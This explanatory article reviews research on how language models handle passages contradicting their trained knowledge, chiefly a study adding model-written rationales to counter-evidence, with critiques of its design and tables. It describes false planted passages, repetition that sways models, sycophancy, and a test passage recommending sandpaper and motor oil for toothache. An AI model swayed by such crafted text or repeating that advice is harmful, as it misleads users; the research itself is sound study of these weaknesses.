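# Reconciling explanations and belief revision in language models

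## What happens when a text contradicts a model's knowledge

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions using both what they learned in training and the text a user gives them. These two sources sometimes disagree. Suppose a user asks a model for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a fishing village on the coast of Tamil Nadu in southern India, and the model answers that most residents fish. The user then supplies a passage in which many residents work in IT, medicine, education, engineering, trading and cargo shipping, and asks again. Should the model keep its answer or follow the passage, and what difference should it make if the passage also explains why professional work has overtaken fishing?

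*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025; final version July 2026) reports the central experiment on explanations of this kind. The Kodimunai question is one of several thousand in the experiment, all taken from existing collections of questions with more than one defensible answer. One of these collections, *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024), was built from articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as inconsistent. Annotators checked each flag, extracted the two contradictory passages, and wrote a question whose answer depends on which passage the reader has seen. This took about half an hour per flag and yielded 253 questions.

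Real disagreements are often ambiguous, which complicates scoring. In one Kodimunai passage, "a significant number" of residents have jobs related to fishing. In the other, "many" work in IT and other fields. Read literally, the passages could both be true, and neither establishes which occupation is the most common. A careful reader who sees only the second passage and still answers "fishing" has made no obvious mistake, even if a study counts that answer as a failure to follow the text.

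What a model should do depends first on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of the passage wants the passage's answer, but someone who pastes in a doubtful web page to learn about the village may be better off with the model's own knowledge. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argued for a more demanding standard, in which a model notices the conflict, locates the words that cause it, and gives both answers so that the user can choose. ChatGPT fell well short of this at the time. When Wang and colleagues asked it to answer once from a passage and once from its own knowledge, it got both answers right 3 percent of the time with a plain instruction and 57 percent with their best prompt.

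An explanation should count for more than a bare assertion because it offers a reason. Suppose the passage adds that schooling has improved and that better links to nearby cities have opened up other careers. A person who accepted this would change their answer, and would also expect Kodimunai to have fewer boats, more commuters and perhaps higher incomes. A person who did not accept it could still report accurately what the passage said. Both would give the same answers on a test about the passage, which is much of the reason experiments on models are difficult to interpret.

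### Weights and prompts

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and in the process the weights come to encode many facts. Researchers use the term *parametric knowledge* for what a model can answer from its weights, without supporting text in the prompt. The prompt is everything the model receives when it answers, including the instructions, the question, the earlier conversation and any documents that a search tool has fetched. The weights and the prompt are the only sources a model can draw on, so when a chatbot searches the web, software pastes the results into the prompt.

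A *context–memory conflict* is a clash between a text in the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguished it from two related problems. In an *inter-context conflict*, texts in the prompt contradict each other, as when a model receives both Kodimunai passages at once. In an *intra-memory conflict*, the model's parametric knowledge is inconsistent, as when it answers "fishing" to one wording of the question and "farming" to another. The classification is still used, for example in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), which applies it to AI agents that consult both stored memories and written procedures.

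Xu and colleagues gave two main causes of context–memory conflicts. The first is that the world changes after training ends, in which case the passage is usually right and the model is out of date. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a later survey, also lists updated information as a common cause. The second is that someone has put false information where the model will read it, in which case the passage is wrong. A model that always followed the passage would be easy to deceive, while one that always relied on its training would miss every later change. The model often has no direct way to determine which cause applies.

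A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Given a question q, a model with weights θ assigns each possible answer a the probability p_θ(a | q). Adding a passage c to the prompt changes this probability to p_θ(a | c, q), but θ stays the same. If the passage moves the model from "fishing" to "IT", the whole difference comes from the added input. In a new conversation without the passage, the model is back at p_θ(a | q), however good the explanation was. Changing θ takes further training or a direct edit to the weights. Xu and colleagues noted that training on new data can erase old knowledge, and that edits can leave a model's knowledge inconsistent.

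A prompt might still change what a model believes. While the passage remains in the prompt, the model could in principle reason from the new claim just as it did from the old one, drawing out its consequences and defending it against a challenge. Whether models do this is an empirical question that the formula doesn't answer.

### What counts as a belief

A model's *belief* here is a stable disposition to answer and reason as if a claim were true. This definition is behavioural and implies nothing about consciousness. *Belief revision* means changing a belief because of evidence or reasons, and adjusting related beliefs to fit.

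A model that answers "fishing" once may answer something else a moment later, so its answers need to be tested for stability. Sun and colleagues used several differently worded prompts to ask the model whether each candidate answer was correct. They counted an answer as a belief only if the model accepted it every time and rejected the alternative. They were this strict because models tend to agree with whatever a user suggests (sycophancy), so a single "yes" is weak evidence of what a model believes. They did not think the filter removed this problem entirely, and they treated the answers that passed it as a lower bound on the model's beliefs.

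A model's *prior answer* is the answer it gives consistently before it sees any contradicting text. The *counter-prior answer* is the answer that the contradicting text supports, which may be true or false. A *counter-evidence passage* is a plausible text that supports the counter-prior answer. In the Kodimunai case, the prior answer is "fishing" and the counter-prior answer is the list of professions.

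The filter covers only half of the definition, because it tests how a model answers but not how it reasons. A model could pass on Kodimunai without drawing any conclusions about the village's harbour or how a storm season would affect household incomes. Passing is therefore good evidence that a model's answer is stable, but weaker evidence that the model holds a belief.

### Early experiments, 2021 to 2023

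The two studies that shaped the field tested models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are no guide to current systems. They still matter because together they raised the puzzle that later researchers tried to solve.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions paired with passages containing the answer. They created conflicts by using a program to replace every mention of the answer with another name, usually of the same type. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model answered "Germany".

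The main model tested was T5, a Google system trained for the study to read a passage and produce an answer. The results cover only questions that the model got right with the unaltered passage, so a wrong answer afterwards must have come from the swap. A model that relied only on the passage would have given the substituted name every time. The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely did so more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75 percent. Many of the remaining answers matched neither name and were usually wrong.

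Larger models relied on memory more. Longpre and colleagues measured this with a *memorization ratio*, the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers. On questions from or close to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5 percent to 2.6 percent. Models trained on poorly matched passages ignored the passage more often. Both results suggest that T5 used its memory because of a learned habit about how far to rely on passages, rather than firm beliefs about particular facts, and that a moderate amount of different training could replace that habit.

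Another problem was that a text with one name swapped is often incoherent, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London", for example, produces a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Given this passage, ChatGPT reasonably answered "Washington D.C." Models may have been rejecting incoherent passages rather than contrary evidence as such.

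Xie and colleagues had language models write the passages from scratch. They first asked a model a question without a passage and had it write out the background to its answer. They then chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate classifier checked that each text supported its answer. Finally, they showed the model its own background text, asked the question again, and discarded the question if the answer had changed. On PopQA, a large set of questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 changed its answer about 4 percent of the time at this stage, and the open model Vicuna-33B nearly 17 percent.

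With two coherent passages in the prompt contradicting its prior answer and none supporting it, ChatGPT kept that answer on PopQA only 3.7 percent of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.9 percent, excluding the few cases in which they chose "uncertain". The passages had this effect even when they were false. One gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website as proof. Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages with swapped names, and the models often kept their prior answers, so newer models alone cannot explain the contrast with the 2021 result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between the two studies to the quality of the evidence.

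In the single-passage tests, Xie and colleagues told the models to answer from the passage, so a model that followed a coherent text may only have been following instructions. The models were also less open to contrary evidence once the prompt contained anything on the other side. When Xie and colleagues paired one counter-evidence passage with the model's own background text, ChatGPT kept its prior answer 43 percent of the time and GPT-4 65 percent. They called this confirmation bias. According to *MillStone* (2025), ConflictBank, a larger test from 2024, also found that models were highly receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with what they already held. Xu and colleagues reviewed the work up to early 2024 and found no definitive rule for which source prevails, though models generally favoured coherent and compelling text.

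The idea that explanations might help comes partly from a smaller test in the appendix of Xie and colleagues' paper. ChatGPT saw two texts, one supporting its prior answer and one supporting a contrary answer. It chose the contrary answer 56.7 percent of the time when both texts were intact, but only 18.8 percent of the time when the researchers cut the contrary text down to the bare answer, with no supporting detail. Cutting the text for the prior answer in the same way barely changed how often ChatGPT chose that answer (42.7 percent with the full text and 43.9 percent with the bare answer).

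If removing support weakens a counter-evidence passage, it might help to add an explanation of why the prior answer seemed right and why the other answer is nevertheless correct. Sun and colleagues wrote such explanations into their own passages, citing the findings of Xie and colleagues and older research on how people change their concepts.

The appendix test is only a hint, however, because a bare answer has fewer words than a full passage as well as fewer reasons, and Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to side with the longer text. The drop to 18.8 percent could reflect the loss of reasons, the loss of length, or both. An experiment on explanations has to separate these two effects before it can attribute any change to the explanation.

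Suppose a model reads a passage about the village of Kodimunai that includes an explanation, and its answer changes from "fishing" to "IT and medicine". The model may have revised its belief, in which case it will answer and reason about the village as a place of professionals while the passage stays in the prompt. The wording may have caused the change instead, in which case a longer, more fluent or more repetitive text would have had the same effect without offering any reason. Or the model may have given the passage's answer because the task seemed to call for it, without changing its belief.

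## The experiment that added explanations to contradicting passages

To find out how an explanation affects a model's answer, Sun and colleagues kept the disputed fact the same and varied the text of the passage and the instructions for using it. A model might see one sentence about Kodimunai's professionals, or a longer version explaining why professional work has grown. The instructions might be to answer only from the passage or to ignore it. If explanations only helped models understand a passage's claim, they should affect the answer when the model has to use the passage but not when it has to ignore it.

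### Finding each model's prior answers

The questions came from *WikiContradict* and ConflictQA, which Sun and colleagues credit to a 2024 study by Wan, Wallace and Klein. Each candidate answer had its own supporting passage. The scoring does not depend on which answer is true, so a model that switches answers has not necessarily become more or less accurate.

To find the answers a model gave consistently, the researchers asked it a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate answer. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its most probable next word, so its replies did not depend on chance.

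The filter started with roughly 13,700 questions and kept 7,250 for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The other five models were older and much smaller, with weights that anyone can download. The filter kept 6,217 questions for Qwen2.5-7B, 4,250 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2,893 for Mistral-7B, 456 for OLMo2-13B and 177 for OLMo2-7B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.) The filter drops a question when a model responds yes to both answers, as well as when it lacks the relevant knowledge, so a small count may reflect a tendency to agree as much as ignorance. Each model also ended up with a different set of questions, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.

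Passing the filter didn't guarantee that a model would give the same answer in another format. The researchers later gave the open models a passage that supported their prior answer, told them to answer from their own knowledge, and offered four options. On average, the models chose their prior answer 67 percent of the time, so about a third of the supposed beliefs didn't reappear, even with a supporting passage and no opposing evidence.

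### Writing the rationales

Each question came with several kinds of passage. One agreed with the prior answer, and the counter-evidence passage supported the rival answer from the same collection. A third kind was deliberately implausible. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to boulders, a plausible passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the implausible passages under instructions to violate real-world knowledge or logic while still fooling an average reader. In one sample, the US Navy adopts the Whitehead torpedo, a nineteenth-century weapon, in 1752.

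GPT-4o also wrote the explanations. A *reconciling rationale* is a model-written explanation of why the counter-prior answer holds although the prior answer seemed right. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the counter-evidence passage, the question and both answers, and asked for a short, logical, well-supported text explaining why the counter-prior answer was correct instead of the prior answer. They also told it to keep as much of the original information as it could, not mention the question, and avoid forced contrasts between the two answers.

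In the Kodimunai example, the counter-evidence passage is a single 22-word sentence listing the fields that many residents work in. The version with a rationale is about 140 words long. It acknowledges that fishing was historically a key activity, then describes a significant shift towards professional work. It attributes the shift to rising education, better access to professional training, and nearby urban centres that have exposed residents to other careers. It ends by placing the village within a wider regional trend and calling the professional occupations "prevalent in the community".

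The original sentence mentions none of these causes. It does not mention a shift either, since it describes only the present. GPT-4o seems to have worked backwards from the answer it had to defend and supplied a history that would make it true. The history is believable and may be correct, but nothing in the passage supports it. Another example in the paper includes a further sentence from the source, which states that the village has no noticeable local industry except fishing. The rationale omits this sentence, which would have been hard to reconcile with its account.

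The rewrite also dropped information. The original sentence lists six fields, including education and cargo shipping. The rationale version names only IT, medicine, engineering and trading. The multiple-choice option that counts as the counter-prior answer lists exactly these four, in the same order, and GPT-4o had seen that answer when it wrote the text. A model reading the rationale could therefore pick the right option by matching words, with less need to work out what the passage implies.

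GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B then answered each question from its passage. The researchers discarded a question if either model missed the intended answer, which removed between 4 and 38 questions for each open model. Human annotators checked random samples of 30 and confirmed that each passage supported its answer and that the scoring key suited the task. A model also had to confirm that each rationale was plausible and explained the conflict. These checks make it likely that the rationales point to the intended answers, but none required evidence that the new claims were true.

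### Five tasks and a problem with grading

In the *context task*, the model must answer only from the passage. In the *memory task*, it gets the same kind of passage but is told to ignore everything it has been given and "only answer the question based on your own belief". If a model started with "fishing" and then read about IT and medicine, the correct answer is IT and medicine on the context task and fishing on the memory task.

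Two more tasks required both answers. In one, the model received a contradicting passage with a warning that the source might be unreliable, and had to combine the passage with its own knowledge. In the other, it received two opposing passages, as it might from a search tool. In the fifth task, the model had to find the sentence in the passage that answered the question and copy it.

On the copying task, the open models scored about the same with passages that contradicted what they had learned as with passages that agreed with it, averaging 72 and 70 on a scale that gives partial credit. They could find the relevant sentence in both cases, so poor reading is unlikely to explain why contradiction hurt their performance on the other tasks.

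All the tasks except copying used four options. For Kodimunai, the options were aerospace engineering, fishing, the list of professions, and farming. Sun and colleagues chose this format because free-text answers need a grader, and they had found that a model acting as grader was also subject to context–memory conflict. On 50 free-text answers, agreement between two human annotators was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with the humans averaged 0.79.

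One disagreement concerned a passage on treating toothache at home, which recommended polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying drops of motor oil. The question was whether a toothache can be treated at home without seeing a dentist, and the answer key, which followed the passage, was "yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was false and dangerous, despite instructions not to fact-check. GPT-4o had used its own knowledge instead of the answer key, although its objection would be sensible outside an experiment.

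Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may make this problem worse, citing how far GPT-5.2's memory-task score fell when the passage contradicted the model's memory. But that drop is evidence of the opposite failure, because a model that fails the memory task follows the passage too readily, while the toothache grader followed its passage too little. GPT-5.2's context-task results are more relevant. It scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B lost about 46 points in the same comparison. These results suggest that the problem persists in a stronger model, not that it gets worse.

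### What the rationales did

The table gives exact-match scores, the percentage of questions on which a model chose only the intended option. "Plain" is the counter-evidence passage alone, and "rationale" is the passage with the explanation added.

| Model | Context task, plain | Context task, rationale | Change | Memory task, plain | Memory task, rationale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
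| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 42.2 | +13.7 | 18.4 | 6.4 | −12.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | −1.7 | 11.9 | 7.4 | −4.5 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 | 20.2 | +4.2 | 31.6 | 18.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 57.4 | +10.2 | 48.5 | 28.1 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 | 85.5 | +15.3 | 25.7 | 4.1 | −21.6 |
| Average | 42.2 | 50.5 | +8.3 | 27.2 | 12.8 | −14.4 |

The rationale made models rely more on the passage in both tasks. This raised scores on the context task, where the passage held the right answer, and lowered them on the memory task, where models were supposed to ignore the passage. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have scored the same on the memory task whatever the passage contained.

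The rationale had a larger effect on the memory task, where the prompt told models not to use the passage. There, adding it made models lose more than half of the correct answers they had given with the plain passage. On the context task, it removed only about a seventh of their errors. Part of this difference may come from errors that no explanation could fix. The open models averaged only 63 on the context task even when the passage agreed with them, and OLMo2-13B scored 26, about the same as random guessing among four options. Its scores on this task probably reflect difficulty with the format more than a response to the rationale.

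The fall in the memory task score has more than one possible explanation. The rationale may have persuaded Qwen2.5-14B that most people in Kodimunai have professional jobs. Asked for its own belief, the model would then choose the professions, which would be scored as an error because the answer key still lists "fishing". A model that was merely distracted by a longer passage would get the same score. The instruction to ignore everything provided doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model might fail to set aside a belief it had just acquired, or might fail to follow the instruction at all.

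GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because Sun and colleagues published its scores with rationales only as bars in a chart. Its other scores show that a much stronger model was also vulnerable to plain counter-evidence. On the memory task, it scored 89.2 with agreeing passages, 33.7 with contradicting ones, and 71.8 when the contradicting passage was implausible. The open models showed a similar pattern, averaging 67, 27 and 49. Models told to ignore a passage did so much better when its claims were absurd, so a passage's influence depends on its content as well as its presence. A rationale may work partly by making the claim more believable.

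Plausibility had no such consistent effect on the context task. Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B scored higher with implausible passages than with plausible ones, while the other three open models scored lower. Qwen2.5-14B changed the most, falling from 70.2 with plausible passages to 41.6 with implausible ones.

On the two tasks that called for both answers, the open models almost never gave both when they faced a plausible contradiction. Qwen2.5-14B was the only partial exception, giving both about 10 percent of the time when it had two passages to read. Adding a rationale barely changed these rates. Although the rationales acknowledged the prior answer and explained it away, they did not lead models to report the disagreement to the user. Wang and colleagues had argued in 2023 that models should report such disagreements.

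### Repeating the passage instead of explaining it

A rationale makes a passage much longer, so the gains on the context task might have come from length. To test this, Sun and colleagues built a *repetition control* by repeating the counter-evidence passage, without adding information or reasons, until it was about as long as the version with a rationale.

On the context task, the repetition control helped about as much as the rationales, and sometimes more, so the gain from rationales is weak evidence that models respond to reasons. On the memory task, repetition distracted models less than the rationales did. The two versions were about equally long, so length can't explain the difference. Something in the rationale's wording or argument influenced models even when the prompt told them to disregard the passage.

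The paper describes this result inconsistently. Its introduction and conclusion warn that repetition harms tasks that depend on a model's own knowledge, but the detailed results describe models as improving on context tasks "without being overly distracted" on memory tasks. Both statements could be true if repetition did some harm, but less than the rationales did. Or the warning may be about contradicting passages in general, which lower memory scores with or without repetition. The heading of the results section also describes repetition as strengthening reliance on the passage more than rationales do, which fits the context task but not the memory task.

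Repetition was strongest in the errors on tasks that called for both answers. Sun and colleagues sorted these errors by what the model had said and averaged the results across models. The figures are percentages of errors, so they show which wrong answers models tended to give but not how often models were wrong.

| Task and version of the passage | Prior answer only | Counter-prior answer only | Neither |
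|---|---|---|---|
| Passage plus own knowledge: plain | 26.1 | 32.0 | 41.9 |
| Passage plus own knowledge: repeated | 15.3 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Passage plus own knowledge: rationale | 20.8 | 35.5 | 43.7 |
| Two opposing passages: plain | 37.4 | 23.1 | 39.4 |
| Two opposing passages: repeated | 14.6 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Two opposing passages: rationale | 35.7 | 23.2 | 41.1 |

When the prompt contained two opposing passages, repeating one of them doubled the share of errors in which the model gave only that passage's answer, but adding a rationale did not change that share. The rationale sharply lowered scores on the memory task, where the model read only one passage, but it gave the counter-prior answer no visible advantage when the prompt also included an opposing passage. Xie and colleagues had seen something similar with plain passages, which lost much of their influence when the prompt also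 contained support for the prior answer.

The repetition result may arise because models tend to give the answer they see most often, and repeating one passage makes its answer appear more often than its rival's. Sun and colleagues call this majority bias and connect it with research on prompt-based attacks, in which repetition alone can strengthen a model's preference for a response. Repetition is therefore an imperfect control for length, because it has an effect of its own. A rationale that has only the same effect as repetition could still work in a different way.

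### Stronger instructions and earlier versions

A model might follow the passage on the memory task because the instruction to ignore it was too weak. To check this, Sun and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B three versions of the instructions, ranging from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". They published a breakdown by type of passage for Mistral-7B. On the memory task, firmer instructions didn't stop the rationale from lowering the model's score, which fell from 18.5 to 8.0 under the weakest wording and from 23.1 to 8.8 under the strongest. On the context task, the rationale raised the score by 12 to 16 points, depending on the wording.

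OLMo2-7B's average over all tasks fell from 45 to 31 when the instructions were most forceful, so stronger wording can also disrupt a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the conflict.

The same instruction test reversed one of the main results for Mistral-7B. In the main results, the model scored 65.3 on the context task when the passage agreed with it and 28.5 when it didn't. In the instruction test, with the neutral wording, it scored 44.8 with agreeing passages and 57.5 with contradicting ones. Sun and colleagues describe the relative patterns as unchanged, which is true of the rationale's effect but not of this comparison. The effect of contradiction on Mistral-7B's context-task score seems to depend on details of the set-up, while the effect of adding a rationale is steadier.

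The reported effect of rationales also changed between versions of the paper. Sun and colleagues posted the first version in June 2025 and a second in September, and labelled the January 2026 version a major revision. In 2025 they reported that rationales had a "negligible effect" on tasks that required only the passage, but in the final paper they report that rationales help on those tasks.

The reason is probably an arithmetic error in the earlier table. On the context task, that table gave Mistral-7B 46.9 with the plain passage and 45.3 with the rationale, while the final paper gives 28.5 and 42.2. The earlier figures are running averages of the later ones. The mean of 65.3 (the score with an agreeing passage) and 28.5 is 46.9, and including 42.2 brings it to 45.3. The same calculation reproduces the other 2025 scores on the context and memory tasks to within a tenth of a point. This averaging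 hid most of the rationale's effect.

One table in the final paper still shows this pattern. It covers only the questions that a model answered correctly when the passage agreed with it, and Sun and colleagues use it to argue that their findings also hold for a model's firmest beliefs. As printed, it shows rationales lowering scores on the context task, which contradicts the main results. For OLMo2-7B, several rows read 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, which are the running averages of a perfect score followed by three zeros. Undoing the averaging for Mistral-7B shows its score rising from about 26 to 46 on the context task and falling from about 27 to 4 on the memory task. The corrected figures support the paper's argument, but the printed ones shouldn't be used as evidence.

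### Weaknesses in the design

OLMo2-7B is the only model that did worse on the context task with a rationale, but its drop of 1.7 points amounts to about three of its 177 questions, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The simple averages above give this model the same weight as Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 6,217 questions. Without OLMo2-7B, the average change is about +11 points on the context task and −17 on the memory task.

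A larger problem is that adding a rationale changes several things at once. The Kodimunai version is longer, more fluent and more assertive than the original sentence. It also adds new factual claims and repeats the answer in the wording of the correct option. Any of these changes could move a model towards the counter-prior answer, even if it doesn't treat the explanation as a reason. The repetition control addresses only length, and does so poorly, because a sentence repeated six times doesn't read like an ordinary paragraph of the same length.

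The rationales also may not reconcile anything. A writer trying to reconcile two claims might conclude that both are partly right, or that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. That would be the better conclusion for Kodimunai, where both passages could be true. But the prompt specified which answer GPT-4o had to support and asked for an argument in its favour. The resulting rationale starts with a concession to fishing, as a reconciliation might, but its purpose is to argue for the specified answer. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to a one-sided case for the counter-prior answer, which may differ from how they respond to a balanced account of a conflict.

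Sun and colleagues tested no irrelevant or faulty rationales, so their results don't show whether models respond to the reasons in an explanation or only to its persuasiveness. The best way to separate the two would be to keep the original Kodimunai sentence unchanged and add paragraphs of equal length and similar style. One paragraph would give relevant reasons, another would give reasons that concern a different village, and a third would argue in a circle, saying that professional jobs are common because so many residents have them. If models revised their beliefs just as much with the irrelevant or circular paragraph, the quality of the explanation could not be the cause. If they revised them more with the relevant reasons, that would be the first good sign that they were responding to the explanation as an explanation.

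## The view that explanations revise beliefs in models as in people

A model that learned in training that Kodimunai is a fishing village has some reason to doubt a sentence about IT workers there. Repeating the sentence doesn't resolve the conflict, but an explanation might, because it can account for both the old information and the new. If schooling and nearby cities have drawn residents away from fishing, older texts would describe a village of fishermen and newer ones a village of professionals. Both would have been accurate when they were written, so a reader who accepts the explanation no longer has to reject either.

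This is the best case for thinking that explanations revise beliefs. That view would also explain why rationales drew models away from their prior answers even when instructed to use their own knowledge, and did so more than repetition of about the same length. If the explanation had changed what a model took to be true, its "own belief" would now be the new one.

Sun and colleagues took the idea from research on people. They wrote that when a text contradicts what people know, further explanation is more likely to convince them. The argument therefore requires good evidence that explanations change people's beliefs by giving them reasons, and some evidence that models resemble people in this respect.

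### Four conditions for changing a concept

The best-known theory of how explanations change minds comes from science teaching. In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982) argued that learning is a rational activity in which students accept ideas because they understand them and find them reasonable, not just "the acquisition of a set of correct responses". Sometimes students can handle something new with their existing concepts, which they called assimilation. Often those concepts are inadequate and students have to replace or reorganise the central ones, which they called accommodation. They proposed four conditions for accommodation, and the Kodimunai rationale meets some of them much better than others.

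People must first feel *dissatisfaction* with the idea they hold. Posner and colleagues expected scientists and students to try smaller changes until they had collected unsolved puzzles and lost faith in their old concepts. The rationale gives almost no reason for dissatisfaction, because it contains no fact that someone who believes in a fishing village would struggle to explain. Even the original counter-evidence sentence easily fits that belief, since many residents could work in offices while even more fish.

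The new idea must also be *intelligible*. Posner and colleagues meant more by this than understanding the words, which is easy with an ordinary paragraph about jobs and schools. They gave a student and a physics instructor the same written explanation of how two observers synchronise their clocks, and asked each to repeat it. The student recited it fluently but never compared it with her own earlier attempt at the problem. The instructor remembered it less well because he had been using it to sort out his own ideas. A recall test would have favoured the student. Experiments that score a model on whether it gives the passage's answer have the same weakness.

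The third condition is that the new idea must look *plausible*, and this is where the rationale helps most. An idea is more plausible when it fits what a person already knows. Posner and colleagues gave the example of physicists before the twentieth century, who were reluctant to accept geologists' figures for the age of the world because none of their theories could explain how the Sun had supplied energy for so long. A claim that a fishing village is full of engineers also lacks a familiar explanation. A rationale that mentions better schools and nearby cities supplies causes that a model already connects with professional work.

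Sun and colleagues also made plausibility central to their experiment, but they defined it differently from Posner and colleagues. They took a definition from a 1992 chapter by Strike and Posner and reduced it to agreement with common sense and basic logic. They then treated every answer in their source collections as highly plausible because people had already verified it. For Posner and colleagues, plausibility depends on what a particular learner believes. A claim that is sensible in general can still be implausible for a model with a lot of contrary knowledge, and the experiment didn't measure plausibility in that sense.

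Finally, the new idea should be *fruitful*, meaning that it leads to further insights. Someone who accepts the account of Kodimunai could use it to predict how many children stay in school or how busy the morning buses are. The experiment tested only the disputed answer, so it offers no evidence on this condition.

The theory also fits awkwardly because Posner and colleagues were writing about central concepts that organise a person's thinking, such as the idea that time passes at the same rate everywhere. The main occupation in the village of Kodimunai is a single fact. This may help the case for revision, because a fact should be easier to give up than a concept on which much else depends. But it also means that a model could change its answer about Kodimunai without any conceptual change.

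Posner and colleagues also did not test whether meeting the four conditions changes minds. They derived the conditions largely from the philosophy of science, then illustrated them with interviews of physics instructors and students who had just finished a unit on Einstein's special theory of relativity, in which moving clocks run slow and moving rods shorten.

Several interviewees followed the explanations but kept their old views. One student read a derivation showing that two clocks would give different readings. She still held that time runs at a constant rate everywhere, and compared the discrepancy to the arbitrary choice of a zero point for potential energy. A tutor on the course accepted that a moving rod looks shorter but felt that the rod itself hadn't changed. Posner and colleagues concluded that an anomaly rarely weakens a belief, because people find it easier to reject the theory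 behind the observation, dismiss the finding as irrelevant, keep it separate from their other beliefs, or reinterpret it to suit what they already think.

Strike and Posner revised the theory themselves in a 1992 chapter, *A Revisionist Theory of Conceptual Change*. They wrote that the original had treated learners as too purely rational and misconceptions as more clearly formed than they often are. The point about misconceptions applies to models too. About a third of the open models' supposed beliefs failed to reappear when the question became multiple-choice, so some of those beliefs may never have been definite enough to need an explanation.

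### Children who blended two ideas of the Earth

Sun and colleagues cite *Mental models of the earth* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1992) for the claim that explanations help to convince people. But Vosniadou and Brewer interviewed children about what they already thought. They did not test whether explanations persuade, either by comparing children who were given an explanation with children who were not, or by comparing the same children's beliefs before and after reading one.

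The study covered first, third and fifth grade. A later summary, *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*, reports that 60 children aged 6 to 11 each answered 48 questions. The first question was what shape the Earth is. Later questions checked what the children meant, because a child who answers "round" may be picturing a flat disc.

Many of the children had heard that the Earth is a sphere and had found a way to accept this while still believing that people live on flat ground. *Children's knowledge of the earth* describes three of these blended models. In the hollow sphere, people live on a flat surface inside a ball. In the dual Earth, a round Earth is up in the sky and people live on a separate flat one. The flattened sphere is round at the sides but flat on top. According to Vosniadou and Brewer, children came to understand that the Earth is a sphere only after reinterpreting the assumptions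 behind their first model. One such assumption, which they discussed in *Mental Models of the Day Night Cycle* (1994), is that unsupported things fall, so a child who believes this has a good reason to put people inside the ball.

These blends can be coherent. The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses an interview with a girl called Darcy, who seems to contradict herself about whether the Earth is round. But she uses "earth" for the round thing and "ground" for the flat thing, so her answers are consistent.

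Later researchers have questioned how common such blended models are. In *Is the world round or flat?*, 59 children aged 6 to 8 and 33 adults answered multiple-choice questions and chose among three-dimensional models. Even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers. So the format of the questions may affect how many blended models researchers find, just as it affected how often the language models gave their prior answers.

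If the children's blends are real, they are more a warning about the model experiment than support for it. Adults had told these children the correct answer, and many of the children accepted the words while keeping much of the old idea. A model could do something similar with Kodimunai, for example by concluding that the professionals live inland and the fishermen by the harbour. None of the four answer options would have revealed this. On the tasks that asked for both answers, models facing a plausible contradiction almost never gave both, but picking two options from a list is a poor way to express a blend.

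### Texts written to correct misconceptions

Research on *refutation texts* comes much closer to testing explanation. In a refutation text, the writer names a common misconception, states that it is wrong, and explains the correct idea. Researchers usually compare it with a text that explains the correct idea without mentioning the misconception. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, pooled 44 comparisons and found an average advantage of 0.41 standard deviations for the refutation texts. If scores are normally distributed, the average reader of a refutation text would outscore about 66 percent of the comparison group.

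This is good evidence that confronting the reader's old idea directly helps. The comparison groups usually read an explanation too, so the advantage can't come just from reading one. The Kodimunai rationale has some of the same structure, since it starts with fishing's past importance and then moves to the present. If models respond as readers do, this part of the rationale should matter more than the added detail about schools and cities. Sun and colleagues did not test the parts separately.

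The comparison is limited because the writer of a refutation text knows which idea is wrong and explains why, whereas GPT-4o wrote rationales for whichever answer the model under test had rejected, whether or not that answer was true. Refutation texts also have a moderate benefit on average, and many readers don't change their minds.

Those readers have many ways to hold on to an old idea. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) described seven responses to data that contradict a person's theory. People may ignore the data, reject them, decide they fall outside the theory's scope, set them aside for later, reinterpret them, make a minor change to the theory, or replace it. Someone who thinks most people in Kodimunai fish would normally still answer "fishing" after any of these responses except the last.

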